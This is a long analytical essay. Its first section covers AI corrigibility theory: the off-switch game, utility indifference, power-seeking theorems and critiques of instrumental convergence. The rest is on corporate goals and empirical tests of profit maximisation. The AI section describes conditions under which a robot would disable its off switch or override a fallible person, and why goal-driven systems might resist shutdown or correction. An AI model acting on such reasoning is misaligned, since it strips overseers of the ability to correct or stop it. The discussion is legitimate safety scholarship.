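Deferring to a person who never errs is worth 4 more than acting at once, because she stops the robot in exactly the cases where it would have done harm. If she errs at rate e, deferring is worth 6 − 10e and acting is worth 2, so deferring is better as long as e is below 0.4, the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts. If the robot were 90% sure that the action was good, acting would be worth 8 and deferring 9 − 10e, so it would defer only to someone who erred less than 10% of the time.

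A robot that is certain the action is worth +10 never gains by deferring. Acting is worth 10, while deferring is worth 10(1 − e), which is less unless the person never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a general version of this result. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the game to a robot that has to estimate the person's preferences from what she communicates. If her rationality is limited, the robot again leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain. Uncertainty isn't enough, though, because a robot that is 60% sure should still bypass someone who errs half the time.

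The robot defers because it treats the person's decision as evidence about whether the action is good. If she pressed the switch at random, she would be wrong half the time, and deferring would be worth only 1. The robot would then have the same reason to guard the switch against her as against lightning.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a more realistic person, who errs mostly when little is at stake. She allows an action worth U with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. If β is 10 and the action is worth either +10 or −10, she errs 27% of the time, so a robot that is 60% sure the action is good should defer to her. When the stakes are only +2 or −2, she errs 45% of the time, and the robot does better by acting without asking her. At +20 or −20, her error rate falls to 12%. This robot would therefore override her only when the stakes are small.

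It can be right for a machine to override a person. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler a big red off switch. But a robot that is wrongly confident about what people want would override competent adults in the same way.

Uncertainty has this effect only because the robot is trying to do what the person wants. The retailer's managers may be very unsure which cancellation page brings in the most profit, but the regulator's order is almost no evidence about that, so they have no reason to comply except the penalties for refusing. They might well defer to a pricing consultant, because the consultant's advice would be evidence about profit. Making a system less sure how to reach a fixed goal therefore won't make it accept correction from people who want something else.

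Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has, so designers can't simply make it as uncertain as possible. Extra uncertainty makes the robot more willing to wait but less able to choose a helpful action, and the loss grows with the number of available actions. In their game, the person's decision is also the robot's only source of information about the goal. If it had other sources, the robot might disable the switch, find out more, and then decide for itself.

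Another approach is to change what the system gains from shutdown. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Stuart Armstrong and Eliezer Yudkowsky looked for a way to adjust an agent's utility function so that it would let people switch it off but otherwise behave as before. For the robot that is certain its action is worth +10, a designer could add 10 to the value of being switched off. The robot would then have no reason either to disable the switch or to keep it working. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that this kind of indifference is the best result the earlier work achieved.

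### How common such goals might be

If nobody knows a system's goal, the argument gives reason to expect resistance only if resisting would help with most of the goals the system might have. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) study this question in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* using Markov decision processes, models in which an agent moves between states and collects a reward that depends on its current state.

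A simple example is a robot that can either shut down permanently or move freely among three rooms. It maximizes its long-run average reward, so it ends up in the state with the highest reward. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four states, and shutdown gets the highest reward in only six of them. In the other 18, the best policy avoids shutdown altogether, because the robot could never leave it to reach a better state. Each room also gets the highest reward in only six cases, but the robot doesn't have to avoid the other rooms because it can pass through them.

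Turner and colleagues prove general versions of this result. When one part of an environment contains a copy of the options in another part, plus some more, at least as many reassignments of any set of rewards favour going to the larger part as favour going to the smaller one. Their measure of an agent's power in state s is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V* is the most reward the agent could collect from s onwards, R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the agent can no longer influence, and E is the average over possible reward functions. The discount rate γ is the weight the agent gives each step's reward relative to the previous step's, and the fraction in front keeps the measure finite when γ is close to 1. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a very patient agent has power of 1/2 in shutdown, 2/3 with two rooms to choose from and 3/4 with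 three.

The theorems assume a finite number of states, an agent that always knows which state it is in, and a policy that is optimal for its rewards. If the agent counts only the reward at the next step (γ = 0), having more options later gives it no advantage. Turner and colleagues say that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI systems will seek power, because learned policies are rarely optimal and designers usually try to specify good rewards. They also construct an environment where the move that leads to more power is best for only a third of random reward functions. A later chapter of *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones.

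### Criticisms of the theorems

Counting the reward functions that favour resistance shows how likely resistance is only if training could easily have produced any of them. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) doubts that it could. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but he could not easily have ended up with the swapped values. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of value assignments that favour crime, but does not make him much more likely to commit one.

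Thorstad also imagines designers replacing the single shutdown state with a large, inescapable network of harmless states, in which the agent does things like count sheep. If the network is big enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. If so, designers would have an easy way to stop a dangerous agent. One could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the sheep-counting states are all much the same, but then the number of states in each part of the environment was never a good guide to where an agent would go.

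The theorems are weak evidence about what trained systems will pursue. This doesn't affect the original argument about a system already known to have a goal that correction would thwart. Thorstad also objects that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity, but this matters less here because avoiding shutdown is itself resistance to correction.

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow thinks that some goals are convergent but that power-seeking is not one of them. According to Tarsney, he warns that defining power as the ability to pursue one's ends without cost makes power useful by definition. Thorstad reports that Gallow also argues that a tendency to keep options open need not lead an agent to disempower people, since having fewer people to interact with would close off some options. This objection applies more strongly to seizing power than to avoiding shutdown, because shutdown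 closes off nearly every option.

Tarsney defends part of the thesis using decision trees, which show an agent's choices and the chance events that follow them. He represents ignorance about an agent's goal by drawing its utility function at random, without favouring any outcome in advance. If one choice makes available every lottery over outcomes that another does, plus others, an agent with a random utility function is more likely to take the first. Survival usually meets this condition, because an agent that survives can still do nothing and get roughly what it would have got by dying.

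Real choices usually open some options and close others, and then the power each choice gives an agent may not predict which one it will make. Tarsney proves this with an example. In the version with four possible outcomes, one choice lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The other choice lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three at 1/6 each.

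- An agent that is happy with everything except one disaster (utility 0, against 1 for the rest) gets 1 from ruling out the disaster and 5/6 from the other choice.
- An agent that wants only one outcome (utility 1, against 0 for the rest) gets 1/3 from ruling something out and 1/2 from raising the outcome it wants.

A retailer that mainly fears bankruptcy is like the first agent, and one that cares only about leading its market is like the second. If a regulator offers a settlement that ends a risky lawsuit but rules out the retailer's most profitable strategy, we can't predict whether the retailer will accept without knowing which kind it is.

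Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence is more informative about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, since the ability to bring about almost any outcome is useful for almost any goal. It may not be very informative about agents in a world like the present one, where seeking power is risky and even the most powerful individuals face limits. Firms normally face these risks and limits too.

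In a reply to critics of their work on AI risk, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne note that Gallow's result assumes total ignorance about what AI systems want. They suggest that assumptions about the environment could strengthen the case for convergence. If people constantly destroy AI systems, replace them with better models and frustrate their goals, a desire for self-preservation is more likely to lead to catastrophe. Such treatment widens the gap between V and W in the inequality above.

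Turner and colleagues work with fixed rewards, and Tarsney assumes that agents are certain their utilities will stay the same, so neither models a correction that changes the agent's goal. Their results are therefore more relevant to shutdown than to retraining, which might change a system's goal without removing any of its options.

### Having a goal without always pursuing it

Grace uses the term "pseudo-agent" for a system that tends to bring about an outcome but does not take every opportunity to secure it. She argues that all real goal-directed systems, including people, are pseudo-agents, because working out the best action in every situation would take too much computation. She describes weak pseudo-agents as systems that make an outcome much more likely but do not look for new ways to bring it about or change themselves to pursue it more consistently.

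She imagines AI systems that behave "like someone who is trying to make Walmart profitable". They would plan and forecast, but wouldn't build nanotechnology to manipulate people's brains, because that isn't part of how they were designed to behave. Such a system might contest a fine because retailers normally do, but never consider hiding records from an inspector.

Grace doubts that commercial pressure will always push systems towards full maximisation. Automating high-level decisions is valuable, but a maximiser with a slightly wrong goal may do things its owner dislikes. She notes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who try to help the company in unforeseen ways.

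An agent may also forgo a useful means because it conflicts with the agent's other goals. Thorstad writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Similarly, a firm whose managers want to obey the law as well as make a profit could pass up a profitable way of evading an order. The instrumental argument is strongest for a system that has one dominant goal and searches widely for ways to achieve it.

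### Telling goal-driven resistance from other obstacles

A correction can fail even if the system has no goal that opposes it. The obstacle may be inertia, such as old code that takes months to rewrite. Those who benefit from the current system may also defend it, even if they are outside it. For example, a creator who earns a living from a recommender's current formula might campaign against changing it.

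These explanations predict different patterns of resistance across corrections. Goal-driven resistance should appear only when a correction threatens the goal. Suppose people with authority over the retailer order three changes that take about the same amount of work. The retailer's goal is profit, and it pays its sign-up team a bonus for each new member.

| Change | If the firm is pursuing profit | If the obstacle is inertia | If the sign-up team is defending its bonuses |
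|---|---|---|---|
| Simplify cancellation, which lowers profit and bonuses | Resistance | Delay | Resistance |
| Enlarge the text on the page, which affects neither | No resistance | Delay | No resistance |
| Stop paying bonuses for members who soon cancel, which lowers bonuses but not profit | No resistance | Delay | Resistance |

Suppose a firm takes three weeks to enlarge the text, three weeks to change the sign-up team's bonuses, and ten weeks to simplify cancellation. About three of those ten weeks are probably inertia, and the other seven are evidence that the firm is resisting the change in pursuit of profit. If changing the bonuses also takes ten weeks, the team's self-interest could explain the extra time in both cases. An analyst who treated the team as the system, with bonuses as its goal, would still call this behaviour goal-driven, so analysts first have to decide whether the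 system is the firm or the team.

Another test is to keep the correction the same and change whether it threatens the goal. The regulator could offer to make up the profit the retailer loses by simplifying cancellation. If the managers were protecting profit, they should stop objecting, but if the old code was the obstacle, the money would help only if they spent it on programmers.

The test depends on what the decision-makers believe. A manager who wrongly thinks that larger text will put off new members may resist a harmless change to protect profit. Managers who pursue profit may still accept a costly order because the fine for refusing is even larger, so the penalties should be the same in the cases being compared. Because real systems are pseudo-agents, one missed opportunity to resist is weak evidence that the goal is absent.

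Researchers can run matched trials of this kind on an AI model many times. A firm rarely receives two orders that differ only in their effect on profit, so an analyst usually has to compare different firms or look for internal records of why managers objected.

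## How a firm comes to have one goal, several or none

A firm's decisions come from many people, who may want different things or disagree about the facts. Even when they all want the same thing, a vote can leave the firm with inconsistent views about how to get it.

Say the retailer's three directors are deciding whether to simplify the cancellation page that earns the firm $5 million a year. All three care only about profit. They agree to simplify the page if a lawsuit over it is likely and would cost more than the page earns, and otherwise to leave it alone.

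| Director | Is a lawsuit likely? | Would it cost more than the page earns? | Simplify the page? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A board's votes can be inconsistent even when each director's views are consistent. A majority can accept each of two premises while a different majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Pettit (2003) calls this the discursive dilemma in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*. It generalises a paradox that the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager identified in courts with several judges.

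List and Pettit's usual remedy is to vote only on the premises and derive the conclusion from them. The retailer's judgments would then be consistent, but it would simplify the page against the votes of two of its three directors. This method can even commit a group to something that none of its members supports. Pettit imagines a company whose three worker-owners must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree to do so if the danger is serious, the protection works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different one of these premises, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each premise still has two votes out of three, so deciding by premises commits the company to giving up the pay rise.

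A board could also restore consistency by giving up a premise. The directors might keep the page and record that a lawsuit is unlikely, although two of them think otherwise. List and Pettit proved that no procedure can guarantee complete and consistent group judgments on connected questions like these if it accepts any consistent views from members, gives every member equal weight and applies the same voting rule to every question.

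The dilemma can also build up over months. In another of Pettit's examples, a political party votes in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September a majority may favour higher spending on everything else too, even though every member has been consistent throughout. Pettit argues that a group with a purpose can't advance it through conflicting decisions and will lose the trust of members and outsiders if it tries. He therefore expects such groups, including business corporations, to settle many new questions by following their past judgments. In his view, a group that does this has a mind of its own, because its judgments can differ from those of all its members.

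This explains how a firm could pursue a purpose consistently, but Pettit assumes the firm already has one. Deciding by premises also gives directors a reason to misreport their beliefs. If Ben wants to keep the page, he can vote that a lawsuit is unlikely, and he will win with Carla's vote. The minutes would then record a belief that only Carla holds.

### When shareholders agree

People usually take a firm's purpose to be whatever its shareholders want, since shareholders elect the directors. Shareholders have different tastes, but under some conditions they will all want the firm to maximise its market value. Suppose a retailer can choose between a project that pays $100 now and one that pays $120 in a year, and the interest rate is 10%. The second project is worth about $109 today. A shareholder who needs cash now should still prefer it, because she can sell her shares at a price that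 reflects the $109. A shareholder who doesn't need cash yet can wait for the $120. Both should want the firm to choose the second project, even though they want to spend the money at different times.

Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, review the conditions for this agreement. People must be able to trade claims on money in every possible future circumstance, and the firm must be too small to affect the prices or wages in its markets. Otherwise, its choices affect more than shareholders' wealth. A General Motors shareholder who is about to buy a car may want the company to charge less, and one who works there may want it to pay more. Shareholders who own shares in many firms care about the firms' combined value, so they may prefer that rivals don't compete too hard.

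Shareholders may also care about people outside the firm. In Hart and Zingales's model, a firm can use a dirty technology that brings in profit π_dirty and does damage d to others, or a clean one that brings in π_clean and does no damage. A shareholder who gives the damage a weight of λ, between 0 and 1, votes for the clean technology when

π_clean > π_dirty − λd.

Suppose the dirty technology makes $150 and does $60 of damage, while the clean one makes $100 and does none. A shareholder votes for clean if λ, the weight they give a dollar of damage relative to a dollar of profit, is above 5/6. Maximising market value would mean choosing dirty, even if most shareholders would vote against it.

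The economist Milton Friedman argued that companies should make money and leave their owners to do good with it. Hart and Zingales accept this for charitable gifts. Instead of giving up $50 to do $50 of good, a firm could pay the money to its shareholders, who could give it away themselves. But if the firm could prevent $60 of pollution by giving up $50 of profit, it may be better placed to act, because shareholders who received the $50 might have no way to undo the pollution.

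Hart and Zingales want shareholders to vote on such questions. They concede that voting has well-known problems, and that market value might be the best available goal if shareholders' social preferences differ enough. Their later paper, *The New Corporate Governance*, reports a dramatic rise in shareholder engagement on environmental and social issues, sometimes in favour of actions that may lower market value. Executives sometimes act on such concerns without waiting for a vote. Zingales (2019) gives the example of Ed Stack, the head of Dick's Sporting Goods, who restricted gun sales and said, "I don't really care what the financial implication is." Stack's decision doesn't show what the other shareholders wanted.

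### Managers' own ends

Shareholders who agree on a goal still need managers to pursue it. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, assume that managers have goals of their own. Suppose a founder who owns all of a retailer could spend $100,000 of its money on a grander office that is worth $40,000 to her. She won't, because she would bear the whole cost. If she sells 90% of the shares and stays on as manager, the office costs her only $10,000, so she will want it.

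Investors who foresee this will pay less for the shares, so the founder bears the cost of her own future extravagance and has a reason to accept supervision. Xu and Farrell (2015), in a presentation on the paper, divide agency costs into spending on monitoring, spending on bonding (assurances that managers give to owners) and the residual loss. The office wastes $60,000, so it isn't worth paying auditors $70,000 to prevent it. Even a sensibly run firm will therefore make less than the highest possible profit.

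Pay can bring managers' interests closer to the owners'. If the founder held half of the shares instead of a tenth, the office would cost her $50,000 and she would do without it. Hart and Zingales also mention having the firm borrow heavily, which leaves managers less spare cash and makes bankruptcy more likely if they waste money.

The threat of a takeover works differently, because outsiders can profit by replacing managers who aim at something else. Suppose shareholders expect the firm in Hart and Zingales's example to use the clean technology, so its shares are worth $100 in total. A bidder who cares only about money offers $120 for the whole firm and announces that if he gets a majority, he will force out the remaining shareholders at a price equivalent to $110. A small shareholder knows her decision will almost certainly not settle the outcome. If the bid succeeds, she gets more by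 having sold. If it fails, she can buy her shares back for less than she received. So she sells, even if she would have voted against the bid. The bidder switches to the dirty technology and gains $30.

A bidder who wanted to clean up a dirty firm would lose money, because they would have to spend at least $150 on a company that would then make $100. Hart and Zingales call the resulting drift towards profit "amoral drift". It would happen whether managers had been spending money on grand offices or on cleaner production, because a bidder can gain by stopping either.

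The argument assumes that shareholders feel responsible only for outcomes their own choice might decide. If they refused on principle to do what they wouldn't want everyone to do, any shareholder with λ above 1/3 would turn down the $120. Hart and Zingales also say hostile bids are now rare in the United States, where common takeover defences in effect force a bidder to win a vote. They think some drift continues because boards and fund managers believe, mistakenly in their view, that they have a duty to maximise market value.

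Jensen and Meckling draw a more radical conclusion from managers' private ends, that a firm has no more motives than the wheat market does. They regard the firm as a web of contracts among managers, workers, lenders, suppliers and customers, and compare its behaviour to that of a market. ProMarket, an economics publication, reports that they treated the corporate form as "a mere legal fiction". According to *On the Origins, Meaning and Influence of Jensen and Meckling's Definition*, their definition of the firm was partly a response to American politics in the early 1970s, and the two economists later used it in public debates about regulating corporations.

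The comparison with a market fits some firms better than others. Prices in the wheat market come from separate bargains, and no trader has to make them consistent with last month's. A board that follows Pettit's procedure has to reconcile its decisions with earlier ones. Jensen and Meckling's description fits the retailer better if each manager does whatever their contract rewards and nobody reconciles the results. But a firm made of contracts can still behave predictably as if it had a goal, and on the predictive account that is enough for it to have one.

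### Competition without a common aim

Competition might push firms towards profit even if nobody in them is aiming at it. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads chosen at random, only one of which has petrol stations. The travellers need petrol to keep going, as firms need profits. An economist who knows which road has petrol can predict where people will still be driving later, although no traveller chose that road for its petrol. If the petrol moves to another road, the pattern of traffic will change without any driver changing course.

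Alchian accepts that managers plan, but he thinks uncertainty limits how far planning can take them. If one choice has a higher average profit and another has a narrower range of possible profits, the goal of maximising profit doesn't determine which to pick. Alchian objects to maximising average profit because that ignores the risk. He expects managers to copy whatever seems to have worked for others. The retailer that adds 30% to all its costs may have copied the figure from a successful chain. Trial and error can also mislead managers. Alchian compares it to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of its own rock without ever finding the top of the mound.

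Firms don't need to maximize profits to survive; they only need to make some profit. A retailer that makes $2 million a year when it could make $5 million is safe as long as its rivals do no better. Long survival doesn't show much skill either. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair plays until the winner of the first toss has lost that lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A century-old firm may also have been lucky, and we can't judge how lucky without knowing how many firms started when it did.

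Friedman (1953) argues in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* that firms behaving as if they were maximising their returns will prosper, while others will lose resources unless somebody outside keeps supplying more. He concludes that economists may assume firms maximise returns, whatever managers say about their methods.

The economist Sidney Winter challenged this in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964). According to Hodgson's *Optimisation and Evolution* (1994), Winter tried to identify the circumstances in which competition would select maximisers. Firms must keep doing whatever made them profitable. If a retailer hits on the best price by luck this year and picks another at random next year, its success won't make good pricing more common. Profitable firms must also grow. An owner who is content with one very profitable shop takes few customers from badly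 run chains.

If firms can expand only by reinvesting their earnings, the ones that maximise profit tend to displace the others. This may not happen when firms can also raise money from investors, because a firm can then grow as long as investors hope it will do well. Competition also weeds out firms only for choices they have actually had to make, so a pricing habit that worked for ten years of steady costs may fail badly when costs jump.

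Even where selection works as Friedman says, it might give a firm a purpose, like the bottle cap's, without giving it a goal. A retailer that simply inherited a profitable cancellation page has no plan for defending it against a new kind of order.

### Departments that take turns

Departments in a large firm usually have different targets. Richard Cyert and James March made this the centre of their theory in 1963. They described the firm as a coalition of groups that may include managers, shareholders, workers and suppliers. According to a summary of their book, *A behavioral theory of the firm* (2024), they thought real firms generally have five goals, which concern production, inventory, market share, sales and profit.

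According to Cyert and March, managers deal with whichever of these goals the firm is currently missing and leave the others for later, rather than working out how much of one is worth giving up for another. *Extending the Cyert-March Duopoly Model* lists this "quasi-resolution of conflict" as one of the theory's main concepts, along with avoiding uncertainty, searching in response to problems, and learning.

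For example, the retailer might aim for 20% of its market and $10 million in profit. In January its share falls to 18%, so the sales department gets permission to cut prices. By April the share is back to 21%, but profit is heading for $8 million, so the finance department has prices raised. Customers leave, and by autumn the sales department is asking for another cut.

Nobody at the firm ever weighed market share against profit. Its prices would do poorly at maximising either one, and its reversals could cost it money in the same way as the circular preferences among suppliers did. Yet anyone who knows the targets and the latest figures can easily predict its behaviour. Such a firm has several goals and switches between them. The theory needs more evidence on how real firms divide their attention. In *A Behavioral Perspective on Attention Allocation Among Multiple Goals*, a study of the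 car industry, Hu (2012) notes that earlier empirical work had covered at most two goals.

### Settling for good enough

A firm with a single goal may stop well short of maximising it. Herbert Simon, who worked with Cyert and March at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, argued that people lack the information and computing power to find the best option, so they satisfice, his term for searching until they find an option that meets some standard. The standard rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they aren't. Augier (2009), in *Cyert, March and the Carnegie School*, writes that all three thought standard economics neglected the institutional and cognitive constraints on decisions.

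A satisficer takes the first option that is good enough, so its choice can depend on the order in which options turn up. Suppose the retailer wants to pay no more than $6 for a mug. The first supplier asks $6.80 and the second $5.90, so the buyer signs with the second and never learns that a third would have charged $5.40. If the third supplier had called first, the firm would have paid $5.40.

A firm that maximises profit will also stop searching early, because searching costs money, but it won't always stop at the same point as a satisficer. If another quote costs $500 in staff time and saves 10 cents a mug on average, it is worth getting for an order of 100,000 mugs but not for one of 1,000. A maximiser would therefore search longer for the larger order, while a satisficer with a $6 limit for both orders would accept a quote of $5.90 for either.

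Satisficing would also change how a firm responds to correction. If the retailer makes $17 million a year and its managers are satisfied with $10 million, an order that costs $5 million leaves them above their target, and they may comply. If it makes only $13 million, the same order leaves it with $8 million, and they have a reason to fight. Managers who maximise profit would have the same reason to fight in both cases, because the order costs the firm $5 million either way.

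### Telling the accounts apart

These accounts often give the same predictions about ordinary decisions, because nearly all of them imply that a firm that loses money for long enough will change or close. They differ on how a firm will respond to a profitable opportunity in a good year, such as when a consultant convinces the retailer's managers that a new supplier would add $1 million a year to profit.

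| What governs the firm | Does it switch supplier? |
|---|---|
| Judgments already on record | Yes, if they imply that it should, even if most directors are against it |
| Market value | Yes |
| Shareholders' welfare | Yes, unless the new supplier does harm that most shareholders would give up the profit to avoid |
| Managers' private ends | Only if their share of the gain is worth the trouble to them |
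| Selection by competition | Perhaps not, but firms that already use such suppliers will grow |
| Departments taking turns | Only when profit is the target that has their attention |
| Satisficing | Only if profit is below its target |

A single refusal fits several of these rows, so it would help more to change one condition at a time. If managers make the switch after receiving more shares, while the firm's profits and targets stay the same, their private ends were probably the obstacle. If they switch after the board raises the profit target but leaves their pay alone, satisficing is a better explanation. In a year when the firm misses its targets for both profit and market share, Cyert and March's theory predicts that managers will fix one and then the other, possibly undoing their own work. Board minutes could show whether the directors ever followed their earlier judgments to a conclusion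 most of them opposed.

Selection is the hardest to distinguish from deliberate profit-seeking, because both can produce the same industry averages. In Alchian's example, wages rise and every businessman surveyed truthfully answers that he has not changed the size of his workforce. The average firm could still use less labour per dollar of capital, because the firms that relied most on labour have gone out of business. Records of individual firms, including those that closed, would show that none had responded to the higher wages, but an economist who saw only the averages might conclude that managers had.

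## Testing whether firms maximise profit

An economist who wants to know whether a firm maximises profit usually can't see the options it turned down. She can see the plans it carried out in different years, though, and a plan that the firm managed in one year was probably open to it in others. At each year's prices, then, the plan it chose should earn at least as much as any plan it chose in another year. Varian (1984), in *The Nonparametric Approach to Production Analysis*, used this idea to test firms' records without assuming any particular formula for their technology. He called the condition the weak axiom of profit maximisation. If p_t lists the prices in year t, and y_t lists the quantities in that year's plan (outputs as positive numbers and inputs as negative ones), the axiom requires

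p_t · y_t ≥ p_t · y_s for every pair of years t and s.

Suppose a workshop turns bars of brass into lamps.

| | Price of a lamp | Price of a bar | Plan chosen | Profit | Profit from the other year's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $10 | $4 | 5 lamps from 5 bars | $30 | $44 |
| Year 2 | $10 | $8 | 8 lamps from 9 bars | $8 | $10 |

The workshop chose the less profitable plan in both years. No fixed technology can make these choices profit-maximising, because it would have to allow both plans in both years. If the workshop had made 8 lamps in year 1 and 5 in year 2, it would have passed the test. It failed because it bought more brass after the price of brass rose. Adding the two years' inequalities gives (p_1 − p_2) · (y_1 − y_2) ≥ 0, so when only the price of an input rises, a firm that satisfies the axiom never buys more of that input.

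Passing the test is weak evidence of a goal. Varian explains in *Goodness-of-Fit in Optimizing Models* (1990) that whenever a firm's records satisfy the axiom, an economist can construct a set of possible plans among which the firm's choices were the best. A workshop that made 5 lamps from 5 bars every year would pass whatever happened to prices, because its records would contain no other plan to compare with that one. On Kenton and colleagues' causal account, a firm like this, which never adapts, has shown no sign of pursuing anything.

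Failing the test is also weak evidence if the violation is small. Varian thinks hardly any firm maximises profit exactly, so nearly every firm will fail a yes-or-no test once there is enough data. He suggests measuring each violation by the extra profit the firm could have made. The workshop could have made 47% more in year 1 (44/30 − 1) and 25% more in year 2 (10/8 − 1). Varian says the acceptable limit depends on the problem, but that 5% is probably reasonable.

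### The farm studies

Farms suit the test because a single farm is normally too small to affect the prices it faces. *Farm-level nonparametric analysis of cost-minimization and profit-maximization behavior* (Featherstone, Moghnieh and Goodwin, 1995) applies the test to the records of 289 Kansas farms from 1973 to 1990. It compares each year's plan with those of the 17 other years, making 306 comparisons per farm. Every farm failed the exact test, with violations in 52% of its comparisons on average. Forgone profit averaged 40%, and the lowest figure for any farm was nearly 11%, about twice Varian's limit.

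Zereyesus, Featherstone and Langemeier, in *Farm Level Nonparametric Analysis of Profit Maximization Behavior with Measurement Error*, repeated the test on 377 Kansas farms with data from 1988 to 2007, and again every farm failed. The 20 years of data gave 380 comparisons per farm. The number of violations varied little between farms, from 184 to 207, with an average of 191.5.

These counts suggest that the farmers weren't making the workshop's mistake. The workshop had two violations in its only pair because it responded to the price of brass in the wrong direction. Twenty years form 190 pairs, so the farms averaged almost exactly one violation per pair. One violation in a pair means that one year's plan would have earned more at both years' prices. A drought or a better variety of seed would produce this pattern even if the farmer had planned perfectly. The earlier Kansas study fits the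 same explanation, with an average of 159 violations per farm across 153 pairs.

Both studies also included a version of the test that allows for technology improving over time. It compares each year's plan only with earlier ones, on the assumption that farmers don't forget how to do things. In the study by Featherstone and colleagues, this reduced the average forgone profit from 40% to 26%. Only 13 of the 289 farms had forgone less than 10%.

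The farmers may also have chosen well, and the records may be wrong. The researchers worked out quantities by dividing what a farm spent by a price index, so a farmer who got a good deal on fertiliser would appear to have used less of it than he did. Zereyesus and colleagues calculated that, on average, such errors would need a standard deviation of about 23% of a typical quantity to reconcile the records with profit maximisation, or 11% if they allowed for improving technology. They report that in earlier work on whole US states, errors of about 3% were enough in nearly every state. The effects of droughts and bargains partly cancel out when researchers add up thousands of farms, so a state's farming can look closer to profit-maximising than any farm in it.

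Weather can affect the results of these tests, as records from New Zealand dairy farms show. For each year, the test compared what farmers' plans earned with what their previous year's plans would have earned at current prices. Across 1,785 pairs of yearly records, the current plans earned significantly less overall, though they earned significantly more in two of the years studied and significantly less in two others. The cows there feed mainly on pasture, but the records didn't include how much grass grew, so a farmer who bought extra feed in a dry year would seem to have wasted money.

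Featherstone and colleagues also tested whether the farms minimised costs, meaning that no other plan in their records would have produced at least as much at lower cost. Profit maximisation requires this, but so do many other goals. A farmer who only wants to keep the family farm at its present size still has reason to run it cheaply. The average excess cost was 11%, and 118 of the farms were within 10%. The researchers conclude that these farmers seem more strongly motivated to minimise costs than to maximise profit.

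Part of this difference may be arithmetic. If a farm has $100,000 in sales and $89,000 in costs, its profit is $11,000. An excess of 11% of its costs is $9,790, or 89% of that profit. On any farm with thin margins, the same amount is a larger percentage of profit than of cost. The cost test also used fewer comparisons, about 81 per farm, because it counts only plans that produced at least as much as the farm did.

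### Testing the goal and the circumstances together

Any test of profit maximisation also tests assumptions about what the firm could have produced and what prices it expected. The workshop's choice in year 1 was sensible if it did not learn how to carry out the larger plan until year 2. It was also sensible if selling 8 lamps instead of 5 would have lowered the price to $8, since the larger plan would then have earned $28 instead of $44.

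Neither excuse works for year 2, when the workshop already knew the smaller plan and could have sold 5 lamps for at least $10 each. But it may have bought the brass before it knew what lamps would sell for. At an expected price of $12, the larger plan would have made a profit of $24 and the smaller one $20. Or perhaps a clerk wrote down 9 bars when the workshop had used 8.75. In that case its profit was $10 and there was no violation. An economist who accepts one excuse for each year can still describe the workshop as maximising profit.

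Cherchye, Kuosmanen and Post (2001), in *Non-Parametric Production Analysis under Alternative Price Conditions*, propose tests for firms that can influence prices or don't know them in advance. These tests are fairer to such firms but harder to fail. If an economist knows nothing about the prices a firm might have expected, every choice passes. This is like Shah's point that any behaviour maximises some utility function, except that here the economist keeps the goal fixed and adjusts the assumed circumstances to fit the behaviour. The test is informative only if the economist has independent evidence about those circumstances.

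A study of the US cement industry shows how much these assumptions can change the result. *Testing Profit Maximization in the U.S. Cement Industry* (Chambers and Rehbeck, 2024) uses yearly industry totals from 1993 to 1998 and records of which of 118 firms were operating, but has no data on what each firm produced. It considers every way of dividing the totals among the firms and calculates the least profit they must have given up in total.

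| Assumption about technology | If firms may make losses | If firms never make losses |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | $348.0 million | $755.1 million |
| May improve every year | $0 | $109.0 million |

The same records therefore show either perfect profit maximisation or a shortfall of $750 million. Chambers and Rehbeck prefer the estimate that shows a shortfall, because the industry updated only six of its kilns in those years and because they expect firms that keep losing money to close.

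But even that figure doesn't mean the cement makers were bad at making money, because the test treats each firm as a price taker, one that cannot affect the market price. The researchers chose cement because people commonly believe the industry is not competitive. A firm that holds back output to keep its price high can fail the test because it is pursuing profit successfully. The researchers also used a single national price for cement, although prices differ between regions.

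### Electricity bids in Texas

Varian's test compares a firm only with itself, so it can't detect a firm that does equally badly every year. A stricter test compares what the firm did with the best it could have done. This requires knowing the firm's costs and how its rivals and customers would have responded, and researchers rarely have that information.

In *Understanding strategic bidding in multi-unit auctions*, Hortaçsu and Puller (2008) studied the Texas electricity market on weekday evenings from September 2001 to January 2003. Generating companies there sold most of their power under private contracts. The grid operator then ran auctions to deal with last-minute changes in demand, in which each company stated how much it would raise or cut its output at each price. Hortaçsu and Puller had unusually good data on the companies' running costs and bids, so they could calculate the most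 profitable bid for each company in each auction. They scored each company on a scale from 0% for not bidding to 100% for the best possible bid.

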